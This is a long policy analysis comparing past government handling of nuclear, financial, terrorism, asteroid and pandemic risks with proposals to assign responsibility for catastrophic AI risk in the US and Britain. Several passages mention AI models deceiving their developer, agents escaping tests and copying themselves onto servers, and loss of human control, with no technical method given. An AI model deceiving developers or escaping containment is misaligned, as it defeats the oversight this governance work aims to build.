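The American cases were all about hacking. Cyber agencies already had staff, budgets and a reason to get involved, and banks could tell Bessent exactly which system they feared for. A report that an unreleased model was deceiving its developer would not threaten any department's existing work as directly, so the speed of the response to Fable is little evidence of how quickly anyone would act on such a report.

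## How governments assigned responsibility for earlier catastrophic risks

The US Congress separated responsibility for nuclear safety from the promotion of nuclear power, created a council to watch for financial crises, merged 22 agencies into a homeland security department, and told NASA to look for dangerous asteroids. Britain names a department in advance to lead on each kind of emergency, a system that Covid-19 severely tested.

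### Nuclear power and the split of 1974

In the United States, the agency originally responsible for regulating nuclear safety also had the conflicting job of encouraging nuclear power. A 1954 act assigned both jobs to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History*.

The conflict appeared within two years, when the AEC considered Fermi 1, a new type of reactor planned about 30 miles from Detroit. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the AEC's safety advisers had too little information to conclude that the reactor could run safely. The chairman had already agreed to attend the groundbreaking, and the AEC granted the construction permit. Years later a cooling problem melted two of the reactor's 103 fuel assemblies, though no radiation escaped.

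The AEC's budget also favoured promotion. In 1974, only $54 million of the $386 million it had for developing and regulating civilian reactors was for regulation. That 14% share was up from under 4% in 1969, but the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) still describes the regulatory division as "weak and undernourished" compared with the development side.

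Utilities and critics of nuclear regulation both came to favour separate agencies for promoting and regulating nuclear power, which the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had combined. Utilities wanted faster decisions, because the average wait for a construction licence had risen from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970, while critics wanted stricter rules. No reactor disaster prompted the reform. Its timing depended on the energy shortage of late 1973, when President Nixon asked Congress to hurry a bill creating an energy research agency. His bill would have moved promotion to that agency and renamed the AEC's regulatory division, but otherwise left the division unchanged. The Senate committee added a research office so that the regulators would not depend on the promoters for evidence about safety. The resulting Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened in January 1975.

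Regulators were slow to change their habits after the split. In March 1979, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted, though without a major release of radiation. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found the NRC "so preoccupied with the licensing of plants" that it had not given primary consideration to safety.

The accident at Three Mile Island suggests that a problem can persist because no one takes charge of it, even inside the agency responsible. In 1977 operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shut off emergency cooling water during an incident, and the operators at Three Mile Island later made a similar mistake. An NRC inspector raised the matter in 1978, but his efforts achieved nothing for about five months. He then went directly to two of the commissioners, and met them a week before the accident. The reactor at Three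 Mile Island had also been in a regulatory "limbo" since receiving its licence, with neither of two NRC divisions paying it enough attention.

After the accident, the NRC stationed two inspectors at every plant, tightened operator training and began reviewing operating data systematically. It issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978. No American commercial reactor has had as serious an accident since, which is some evidence that regulation improved. But the accident also frightened the industry into creating its own inspection body in 1979, so the NRC was not solely responsible for this record.

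Stricter oversight may have made reactors slower and more expensive to build. The first reactor at the Beaver Valley plant took six years from construction permit to operating licence, and the second, which was under construction during the accident, took 13. But construction costs had started rising and reactor orders had slowed before the accident. In a 1994 study that utilities commissioned, 41% of the plant employees surveyed reported retaliation from the NRC for not complying with its requests. Three years later, however, congressional auditors complained that the NRC tolerated declining performance at some plants.

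The separation between promotion and safety is now under some pressure. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to add the benefits of nuclear energy to its mission statement, and President Trump later ordered it to review all its rules. Longstreth and colleagues want faster licensing but warn that sweeping changes could damage public confidence in the NRC's independence.

### Systemic financial risk and a council of regulators

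Before 2008, no American regulator was responsible for the stability of the whole financial system. The insurance company AIG is an example. It had sold huge amounts of credit default swaps, which are promises to cover losses if a borrower defaults. Some of these covered bonds backed by mortgages. A 2000 law had exempted most credit default swaps from regulation. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a small federal agency for savings banks, supervised AIG's parent company because AIG owned a savings bank. When AIG came close to collapse in September 2008, the government committed up to $182 billion to save it.

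Officials then had to improvise. The Treasury asked Congress for about $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets, with very few limits on how the secretary could spend it. The House initially rejected the plan. The stock market fell sharply before Congress passed a bill, according to the legal scholars Posner and Vermeule.

In 2010 Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which has ten voting members, including the Treasury Secretary as chair. The council has a duty to identify threats to financial stability, and its research office can subpoena data. Fees on large financial companies fund both the council and the office. The council therefore does well on three of the tests of ownership (duty, money and information), but its authority is weaker. It can place a large nonbank company under the Federal Reserve's supervision if two thirds of the members, including the chair,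 agree. Otherwise it mostly makes recommendations, and a regulator that rejects one has to explain why.

The council used its strongest power, designation, on four companies in 2013 and 2014. GE Capital sold most of its lending business and left the list, which is roughly what the law's supporters hoped for. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a judge struck down its designation, partly because the council had not considered the cost to the company. The council released AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018, which left no companies on the list. The two companies may have become safer by then, but their releases also followed a change of president.

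The council's recommendations have had some effect. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission abandoned stricter rules for money market funds, which many savers treat like bank accounts. The council then publicly proposed its own reforms, and the commission adopted new rules in 2014. But investors rushed to withdraw money from some of these funds in March 2020, and the Federal Reserve had to step in again. In 2023 Silicon Valley Bank failed within days, although its supervisors had known about many of its weaknesses. The council is probably better than having nobody look at the whole system, but the members with direct power over a bank or a fund can still fail to act.

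### Homeland security and the costs of a merger

Many American agencies worked on counterterrorism before September 2001. A White House coordinator had tried since 1998 to align their work but could not give them orders. The 9/11 Commission, which Congress and President Bush set up to investigate the attacks, found that the CIA had learned in early 2000 that one future hijacker held an American visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles. Officials did not add either man to a watchlist until August 2001. The Commission compared the agencies to hospital specialists with no doctor in charge of the patient.

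Congress passed the act creating the Department of Homeland Security, the biggest reorganisation, in November 2002, 20 months before the 9/11 Commission reported. Another commission had recommended a homeland security agency in early 2001, but Bush preferred a White House office until he changed his mind in June 2002. The new department combined 22 agencies and about 180,000 employees. It did not include the CIA or the FBI, whose failure to share information was central to the 9/11 Commission's diagnosis.

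*Crisis Bureaucracy* (Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast, 2006) argues that the merger that created the Department of Homeland Security also served purposes unrelated to terrorism. It gave the president more control over agencies with many civilian duties. Those agencies took on security work without enough new money, so they had to draw resources away from their older work. Cohen and colleagues see a similar motive in earlier reorganisations, including President Carter's creation of the Energy Department.

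The Coast Guard, which enforces pollution and ship safety rules as well as guarding ports, became the largest bureau in the new Department of Homeland Security. Legislators from both parties had tried to keep it out because they feared its regulatory work would suffer. Cuéllar concludes in *Hidden Environmental and Regulatory Implications of Homeland Security* that budget changes, new missions and the reorganisation constrained that work. Congress had included a clause in the Homeland Security Act to protect the Coast Guard's other missions, but officials still had to choose how to use each ship and crew. The result resembles the neglect predicted by theories of agencies with multiple goals. The shift was not necessarily a mistake, because many Americans might have accepted worse environmental enforcement in exchange for safer ports.

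In 2005, Hurricane Katrina exposed a more serious problem with the merger. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), previously independent, had lost some of its responsibility for preparing for disasters. FEMA's poor response to the hurricane had several causes, including inexperienced leaders, but in 2006 Congress gave it back much of its preparedness work and protected it from further reorganisation by the department.

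It is hard to tell whether the department reduced terrorism. The United States has not had another attack on the scale of September 2001, but it also reformed its intelligence agencies, fought wars abroad and began strengthening airport security before the department existed. In *Sending the Bureaucracy to War*, Zaring and Baylis (2007) examined other cases in which officials used civil agencies against terrorism. They concluded that fighting terrorism should rarely be the main reason for a new administrative programme, in part because civil regulators lacked the expertise.

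### Asteroids and an owner without a disaster

The United States assigned responsibility for asteroids without first suffering an impact. In July 1994 astronomers watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter, which made the danger to Earth easier to imagine. In 1998 NASA agreed to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across within ten years. A 2005 law extended the search to objects of 140 metres or more, with a deadline of 2020.

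Congress also passed a law in 2008 requiring the president's science adviser to recommend which agency should protect the country from an asteroid on a collision course and which should try to deflect it. The adviser replied in 2010, giving NASA the lead on finding asteroids and warning about them, and FEMA the lead on preparing the public.

NASA was slow to build an organisation for planetary defence. In 2014 its inspector general found that one official was running a loosely organised programme whose budget had grown from $4 million to $40 million in five years. Part of that increase followed a meteor that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 and injured about 1,500 people. NASA set up its Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016.

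The results are good but incomplete. NASA reached the target for the largest asteroids a few years late, and by 2025 astronomers had found fewer than half of the objects at least 140 metres across. In 2022 a NASA spacecraft deliberately hit a small asteroid and shortened its orbit by about half an hour, showing that deflection can work. The warning system also worked during a real alarm in early 2025, when the estimated chance that a newly discovered asteroid would hit Earth in 2032 rose to about 3%. Further observations reduced the estimate to nearly zero within days, and the public could follow each revision.

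Asteroids are an unusually easy risk to assign to one agency. NASA already had astronomers and spacecraft, so the task suited its culture. NASA does not have to compel anyone, and no industry loses money when it discovers an asteroid. Officials can also measure progress by comparing the number of asteroids found with the estimated total.

### Lead departments and risk registers in Britain

The British government names a lead department for each risk in its classified National Security Risk Assessment, which covers the most significant risks over the next two to five years. That department is responsible for planning, response and recovery. The government also publishes a shorter version of the assessment, the National Risk Register. Officials estimate the likelihood and impact of the register's acute risks based on a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a severe but plausible version of the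 event.

A register can show ministers who should be preparing for what, but only for the scenarios its compilers choose to include. Covid-19 matched neither of the two closest scenarios. Since 2005, officials had described pandemic influenza as the country's most significant emergency risk, and the Department of Health and Social Care was the lead department for it. In the 2019 assessment, officials assumed that an influenza pandemic could kill 820,000 people, while any other new infectious disease would kill about 200. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in Britain.

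Hallett (2024), in *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom*, found that Britain had been "ill prepared" for a catastrophic emergency. Hallett, a retired judge who chairs the official inquiry into the pandemic, acknowledged that politicians are tempted to deal with immediate problems before events that may never happen. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry identified five flaws in the way officials assessed risk:

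- They relied on a single scenario, pandemic influenza.
- They planned for the effects of a disease and gave too little thought to preventing its spread.
- They paid too little attention to how one failure, or the response to it, could cause others.
- They overlooked long-term risks and their effects on vulnerable people.
- They did not connect the assessment to the equipment, skills and plans needed.

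Between 2008 and 2019 the assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had a national plan for SARS, an earlier coronavirus disease. The Inquiry asked for the plan, never received it, and was not satisfied that it had existed. The government's chief scientific adviser, Mark Walport, told the prime minister in 2013 that the assessments were not leading to enough work on prevention. He raised the problem twice more in 2014.

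The planners had reasons for some of these choices. Experts across the Western world considered influenza the greatest threat of its kind, and the head of the emergency planning secretariat said that her team lacked the capacity to prepare for many more scenarios. The Inquiry also had the benefit of hindsight. But SARS and a related disease had already shown that coronaviruses could be dangerous, and the Inquiry concluded that officials could have foreseen a coronavirus pandemic.

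The Inquiry's criticism of lead departments is the most relevant to AI. The health department could plan for hospitals, but a pandemic plan might also need to include lockdowns, school closures and payments to people who could not work. The department could not settle a disagreement with the Treasury about those payments, or direct the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Michael Gove, a former Cabinet Office minister, told the Inquiry that "too much was asked" of the health department early in the pandemic, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*.

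A 2022 government review found that the system could stall when a new kind of crisis did not fit within one department. Departments were sometimes reluctant to take responsibility, and the Cabinet Office was sometimes reluctant to give it up. The system therefore produced both the gaps and the overlaps in responsibility that rival theories predict.

The Inquiry recommended abolishing the lead-department model for emergencies that affect the whole of government, calling it "fundamentally unsuited" to them. It wanted the Cabinet Office to lead preparation instead, because only that department combines the prime minister's authority with oversight of other departments.

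The UK government (2025) refused to abolish the lead department model. It argued that naming a lead department makes clear who is accountable and leaves the work with the people who know the subject best. It promised to give the Cabinet Office a larger role in catastrophic risks, with plans that specify who decides what and when a problem is serious enough to need central leadership. The prime minister still decides when to move to a centrally led response. The government later reported that officials had written such plans for several kinds of emergency, including pandemics.

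A central team without virologists would write a poor pandemic plan, but the health department cannot make the Treasury pay for a good one. The compromise could combine the department's expertise with the central team's authority, but after a failure the lead department and the Cabinet Office might blame each other.

### Where AI fits in the British system

The 2023 register listed AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge that gradually makes other problems worse. It referred to the planned central function as a way to monitor that risk. In July 2025 the government moved chronic risks into a separate published analysis. Acute risks, such as a cyber attack on the electricity grid, stay in the register, which gives a scenario and estimates of likelihood and impact for each.

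The distinction makes some sense, because AI affects many risks already in the register. The existing plans for a biological attack would cover a terrorist who used a model to make a pathogen. But an agent that escaped its developer and copied itself onto servers across the country would be a sudden emergency unlike any of the older risks. If officials treat AI only as a gradual influence on other dangers, they may never have to write a scenario for losing control of it.

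It is unclear which department would lead in that case. The Cabinet Office is the most likely, since it now runs AI strategy and AISI, but the culture department and the NCSC share planning for escaped agents. Putting the Cabinet Office in charge would be close to what the Covid-19 Inquiry recommended, if the office also had enough experts and a duty to prepare other departments.

The Inquiry's criticism about prevention also applies here, because that planning assumes an agent has already escaped, much as the influenza plan assumed that the disease would spread.

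### The American law on global catastrophic risk

The closest American equivalent to a catastrophic risk register is the assessment required by the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in December 2022 as part of a defence bill. The act covers events that could cause human extinction or seriously set back civilisation worldwide. The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA must coordinate the assessment, which covers the next 30 years, and repeat it every ten years. They must then plan how to protect civilians and test the plan in an exercise.

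The two agencies commissioned the assessment from a research centre that RAND runs for the department. The act set a one-year deadline, but RAND (2024) did not publish the assessment until October 2024. It covers AI, asteroids and comets, sudden climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes.

RAND's researchers treated AI partly as something that makes other dangers worse, and considered how it could contribute to nuclear war, pandemics, environmental damage and the breakdown of government, the economy or critical infrastructure. They also considered whether humanity could lose its power to shape its own future, which is close to loss of control, and stressed how uncertain the risk and its timing were. This was an early official American assessment that took the possibility of such a loss seriously.

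The assessment has had little visible effect on who is responsible. The act requires Homeland Security and FEMA to study and plan, but gives them no new power over AI developers, laboratories or nuclear arsenals. It is unclear whether they finished the plan for protecting civilians or held the exercise. In January 2025 President Trump suggested abolishing FEMA and created a council to review it, which left the agency's own future uncertain. His June 2026 order on frontier models gave FEMA no role in the new benchmark or framework.

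Outside organisations have continued to describe the problem. In May 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* offered policymakers another framework for how AI could worsen cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear risks. Such reports can help officials understand the danger, but they do not make anyone responsible for dealing with it.

The ten-year cycle suits supervolcanoes much better than AI. British officials now revise parts of their assessment several times a year. The next required American assessment may not come until the 2030s, although the department could commission one sooner.

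### What the cases share

In all four American cases, people had identified the problem well before Congress or an agency reorganised responsibility for it. The choice of early warning in the table is partly a judgement. For example, the delay over terrorism would be more than nine years if counted from the first bombing of the World Trade Center in 1993.

| Risk | Early warning | Change | Delay | Main prompt |
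|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents | Fermi 1 dispute, 1956 | Split of the AEC, 1974 | 18 years | Energy shortage, slow licensing and distrust of the AEC |
| Financial crises | Near-collapse of the hedge fund LTCM, 1998 | New council, 2010 | 12 years | The 2008 crisis |
| Terrorism | Call for a homeland security agency, early 2001 | New department, November 2002 | Under 2 years | The September 2001 attacks |
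| Asteroids | Comet strikes on Jupiter, 1994 | NASA office, 2016 | 22 years | Pressure from Congress, the Chelyabinsk meteor and a critical audit |

Only two of these reforms followed a disaster at home, which counts against the theory that governments act only after shocks. The table does support the weaker claim that shocks speed up reform, since the fastest change followed the most shocking event and the slowest followed none. Speed also had a drawback, because Congress created the homeland security department before investigators had finished working out what went wrong. The nuclear bill moved more slowly, and senators had time to add an independent research office.

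Making an agency responsible for a risk was rarely enough. The NRC had a clear duty and strong powers in 1979, but its managers did not act on what an inspector knew. NASA had a legal target for more than a decade before it created a proper office. In both cases, much of the improvement came after an outside investigation or audit showed what was missing.

The bodies with the best results could also act without much help from other parts of government. The NRC can refuse a licence, and NASA can search the sky without anyone's permission. The financial council depends on regulators who keep their own powers and priorities, and Britain's health department depended on the Treasury. A body responsible for AI would similarly depend on others unless lawmakers gave it powers over developers or other departments.

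### The cases that nobody studies

These examples may exaggerate the importance of having an owner, because scholars and official inquiries tend to study disasters and reforms. Suppose 180 of 200 serious risks have no owner, and one in ten risks ends in disaster whether or not it has an owner. Of the 20 disasters, 18 will have had no owner. A researcher who studies only those disasters could mistake this for strong evidence that assigning an owner helps, although having one made no difference.

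To avoid this mistake, researchers would also need to study gaps in responsibility that did no harm. For instance, nobody has a duty to prevent a supervolcano from erupting, and so far this has not mattered. Such cases are hard to find because officials seldom record which problems they are not managing, and no inquiry follows when nothing happens.

Successful prevention is easy to overlook. In 1998 President Clinton appointed one official, John Koskinen, to coordinate work on the year 2000 problem, a flaw that could make computers misread dates. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, but that alone doesn't show whether organisations' repairs had prevented failures or the danger was smaller than people feared.

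Inquiries also make warnings look clearer than they were. The Davis-Besse inspector was right, but NRC managers in 1978 would have had many other concerns to weigh against his. The President's Commission found that the agency had no reliable way to sort important warnings from the rest, which is a fairer criticism than missing one warning and stronger evidence of a failure.

### How AI differs

AI changes much faster than the technologies in these cases. A nuclear regulator could spend years examining one reactor, whose design would still be in use decades later. In AISI's hardest hacking test, OpenAI's models went from never succeeding to always succeeding within months. If an agency took two years to write its first rules, they might cover the wrong dangers.

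The government also starts with much less expertise in AI than it had in nuclear technology. The AEC had developed nuclear technology in its own laboratories, so when Congress split it in 1974, experienced staff could move to the new regulator. The Senate committee expected most of the AEC's 54 safety research managers to transfer. Most experts in frontier AI work for the companies a regulator would oversee, and those companies pay more than the government does.

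Nuclear reactors are large, stay in one place and need special fuel, which makes them relatively easy to find and inspect. The most capable AI models need large data centres for training, which regulators could also find. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, or someone steals them, copies can run in many countries at once. This makes prevention before release more important for AI than it was for nuclear power, where inspectors could still close a plant that had operated for years.

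The nuclear and financial systems could survive a serious failure, so regulators could learn from it. The accident at Three Mile Island destroyed a reactor without killing anyone, and the NRC then changed its methods. An AI catastrophe might leave no such opportunity, so officials would have to learn from smaller incidents. They can learn something from the AI agents that escaped from tests in 2026, as the NRC could have learned from the incident at Davis-Besse.

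## Proposals for giving the risk an owner

By early December 2026, politicians, campaigners and researchers had proposed many ways to assign responsibility for catastrophic AI risk within government, but neither Congress nor Parliament had enacted any of them. The most modest proposal would write an existing testing team's job into law, and the strongest would create a regulator that could stop an AI release.

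### A stronger American institute

The AI Security and Innovation Act, by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would legally require CAISSI to do roughly what it does now, so a Commerce Secretary could no longer simply close it. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, up to twice the centre's 2026 appropriation.

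Obernolte himself called that sum insufficient. He proposed an amendment for $100 million a year, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. Transformer attributes the lower figure to a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. The bill also calls for a study of whether the centre should leave NIST and whether it needs more powers.

Under the bill, a company could still refuse a test. Supporters can reply that a secure institute would attract better staff, and that AISI has gained influence without legal powers. Those are good reasons to pass the bill, but AISI lost access to new American models for 17 days in September, which weakens the case for going no further.

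Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan have also drafted a much broader bill, the Great American AI Act. It would authorise $100 million for the centre and move it out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. Every frontier developer would need an independent auditor licensed by the centre, but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

The draft would also override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Most Democrats considered that provision too broad, which left the draft with almost no chance of passing in this Congress. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

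Its sponsors have since tried to pass it in pieces. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes one piece, the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers. A separate House bill from July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The Obernolte bill lacks that authority.

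House committees cleared 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump could veto what they pass. Some Republicans are interested too, including seven of the 26 founding members of a House AI safety caucus formed in November. The caucus cites loss of control among its concerns (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

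### Moving the work to the Energy Department

Even with a bigger budget, CAISSI would still be in a department whose main mission is economic growth. Transformer's sources say some lawmakers have therefore considered moving it to the Energy, War or State departments.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would have the Department of Energy run the testing programme. Developers of advanced models would have to take part and hand over information, including code, on request. A company that released a model without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill explicitly covers loss of control. It makes taking part a condition of release, but does not clearly let the department block a model that does badly in the tests.

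The Energy Department has supercomputers, staff with security clearances and experts on nuclear weapons. However, it also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so it may not judge them impartially. In 1977 it absorbed the agency that had promoted nuclear power since Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission. Defenders of putting the department in charge of AI risk can reply that every department with the right expertise also wants to use AI or sell it abroad. A new independent agency would avoid more of these conflicts but take longer to set up.

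### Senator Cantwell's framework

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, outlined a stricter system on 7 October. Under her plan, described in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), NIST would write enforceable standards with help from other agencies. Developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit had confirmed that it met the standards.

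The standards would cover cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, automated self-improvement and agents that escape from secure tests. Open-source models would have their own standards. An unfavourable audit would delay a release, whereas under the Great American AI Act a company could ignore one.

Auditors could start work while a model was still in training, leaving only the final checks for the end. This would weaken an objection companies could raise, that waiting for an audit would help their Chinese rivals. Disagreements between a developer and its auditor would be harder to handle, so a bill based on the framework would need to name an official who could settle them quickly. Cantwell could become the committee's chair in January, which would give her a good chance to turn the outline into a bill.

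### A British regulator separate from the tester

In Britain, much of the debate is about whether AISI should become a regulator or work alongside a new one. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of powers to see models and halt their deployment as one of ten gaps, and it also wanted to protect the voluntary cooperation AISI depends on. Together, these aims favour giving the powers to a separate body. In September, Parliament's human rights committee called for a new body to oversee the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*).

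*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposed a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development. It would work from broad principles, which are easier to apply to new techniques than detailed rules. *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* (Ritchie) argues that AISI can only advise, in response to people who think it already provides enough protection.

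ControlAI, a campaign group, would instead make AISI the regulator. One argument for having the same body do research and regulation is that nobody yet knows how to make powerful AI safe, so regulators need to be close to the research. A proposal for a British national laboratory, described in *Tony Blair Institute AI safety work*, called for "an unusually close combination of research and regulation". Britain may also have too few experts to staff two bodies.

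One argument for keeping AISI separate from the regulator is that companies may be more open with a tester that cannot fine them. American aviation separates crash investigation from regulation. A compromise would give the regulator a legal right to AISI's results and a few experts of its own, much as Congress gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) its own research office.

The government has been less ambitious. It once promised to put AISI on a statutory footing, but in order to strengthen its voluntary role, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. In November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out four principles: human control, transparency, independent verification and "AI for good". He suggested that independent experts might work inside the AI companies (transcript in Byrne). The NRC similarly stationed inspectors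 at every nuclear plant after Three Mile Island, but it also had the power to close a plant. Burnham's principles do not specify who would enforce them.

### A coordinator with power over budgets

Governments could also keep the existing agencies and give one official control over their spending on AI risk. The United States has tried versions of this. The director of its drug control office must certify whether agencies' drug budgets are adequate, and in 1997 refused to certify the Pentagon's. The Director of National Intelligence has stronger powers, since he decides the budget that goes to the president for most intelligence work. Jay Clayton holds that post and also leads the Super Intelligence Force, so he already has this power over intelligence agencies, but not over CAISSI or the health department.

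A coordinator could use budgets to pay for work that no agency wants to do, such as planning for loss of control over AI. This would have to happen before an emergency, because budgets change too slowly to help during one. A British coordinator would need the Treasury's agreement or a separate fund, because the Treasury controls departments' spending.

The table compares the designs on the five tests of ownership. The last three rows depend heavily on how lawmakers wrote the details.

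| Design | Duty | Authority | Money | Information | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Test models | None over developers | Up to $20m a year | What companies agree to share | Commerce Secretary |
| Great American AI Act | Test models and license auditors | Can require an audit, but not changes to a model | Up to $100m | Audits | Commerce Secretary |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Evaluate advanced models | Fines for refusing to take part | Needs an appropriation | Compulsory | Energy Secretary |
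| Cantwell framework | Write and update standards | No release without a successful audit | Needs an appropriation | Audits and required disclosure | Shared by NIST and the auditors |
| Separate British regulator | Prevent serious harm from models | Can stop a release in Britain | Taxes or fees on developers | Compulsory | Head of the regulator |
| Budget coordinator | Make agencies prepare | Over agencies only | Can redirect agencies' spending | What agencies pass on | One named official |

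### The case for keeping authority dispersed

Supporters of dispersed authority first point to the expertise of existing regulators. When asked in July 2025 about statutory powers for AISI, the minister Feryal Clark said that existing expert regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* praised the sectoral approach as adaptable, but noted that many regulators lack technical expertise and that frontier AI may need a more centralised approach.

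Spreading responsibility across agencies may also protect against capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. A single AI regulator would deal with only a few companies and hire many of its experts from them. Companies should find it harder to win over half a dozen agencies with different interests. But each of those agencies is weaker than a single regulator would be. In 2024 Greg Clark, then chair of the Commons science committee, worried that British regulators had too few resources compared with the big developers, according to Computer Weekly.

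If a single regulator missed a danger, or a new president appointed someone who opposed its work, there might be nobody else to act. But having several agencies adds little protection if they all rely on the same information from a company. Keeping an independent tester alongside the regulator would provide a second check without dividing the power to stop a release.

Finally, companies fear the cost of another regulator. But dividing responsibility among several regulators also causes problems. Ritchie and colleagues point out that the British government acknowledged in 2021 that a sector-led approach could produce contradictory rules and overlapping mandates. A law limited to the largest developers would spare most firms, and reporting incidents to a single office could be simpler than reporting to three American states with different requirements.

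These arguments support leaving everyday uses of AI to sector regulators, but they are much weaker for unreleased models.

### A dangerous result on a Friday

Suppose a government institute finds on a Friday that a new model would give a novice serious help making a biological weapon. The company plans to release the model on Monday. The table compares three designs, assuming that the separate regulator has emergency powers and that the law requires testers and developers to report such results.

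| | Stronger institute | Separate regulator | Budget coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be told | The institute's superiors, with the company told as a matter of practice | The regulator, by both the institute and the company | The coordinator, by the institute's department |
| Who can stop the release | The company, unless officials find an older power that applies | The regulator | The company, although the coordinator can ask the national leader to intervene |
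| Who answers afterwards | The company for the release, and the department for its handling of the warning | The head of the regulator | The coordinator for poor preparation, and agencies for powers they did not use |

If a stronger institute were the only change, American officials might have to improvise, as they did with Anthropic's models in June. An export letter would be too late if it arrived after a company had published a model's weights.

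A regulator could order a two-week pause while specialists repeated the test. The regulator would need someone on duty at the weekend and a clear standard for acting on incomplete evidence. A British order would not stop an American company from releasing the model elsewhere. Cantwell's framework would block the release by default until the model had passed its audit.

The company may have less reason to pause than society does. Suppose that a pause would cost it $500 million and remove a 1 in 2,000 chance of a pandemic that would do $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $2.5 billion, five times the cost of the pause. But if the company can lose at most $500 billion, its own expected loss is only $250 million, half the cost of the pause. Many executives would delay anyway, for moral reasons or to protect the company's reputation, but the power to stop a release matters for those who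 would not.

### Likely failures and remaining gaps

Earlier risks suggest how each design could fail. An institute's warning could go unheeded, as the NRC inspector's did for months before Three Mile Island. A regulator might focus too much on routine approvals, as the NRC did at the time, or grow cautious after losing in court, much as the financial stability council stopped designating companies after MetLife's lawsuit. A coordinator might be unable to give agencies orders, like the White House counterterrorism official before 2001. Power over budgets would help, but it would not let the coordinator command anyone during a crisis.

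The proposals also differ in how well they cover models that companies never release. In the Friday example, officials had a deadline because the company planned a launch. If the company had kept the model for its own researchers, the institute might never have tested it. The Obernolte bill would not change that. Under the Great American AI Act, a company could keep using a model internally against its auditor's advice. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill could require a company to disclose information about such a model, but its ban applies only when a company gives outsiders access.

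Cantwell's framework covers loss of control and calls for standards on both development and deployment, but its audit requirement applies at release. The Commons committee's list of gaps includes training, containment and internal use. ControlAI's proposal for the United States goes further: it would require licences for frontier development, starting with training, and prohibit autonomous self-improvement and escapes from test environments.

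Requiring developers to get a licence before training a model could stop a dangerous system from being built, but officials would have to judge the model before anyone could test it. They might block harmless research or approve something dangerous. A less intrusive law would require developers to report their most powerful internal models to a regulator, which could order a pause if testing found serious danger. California already requires developers to report some risk assessments.
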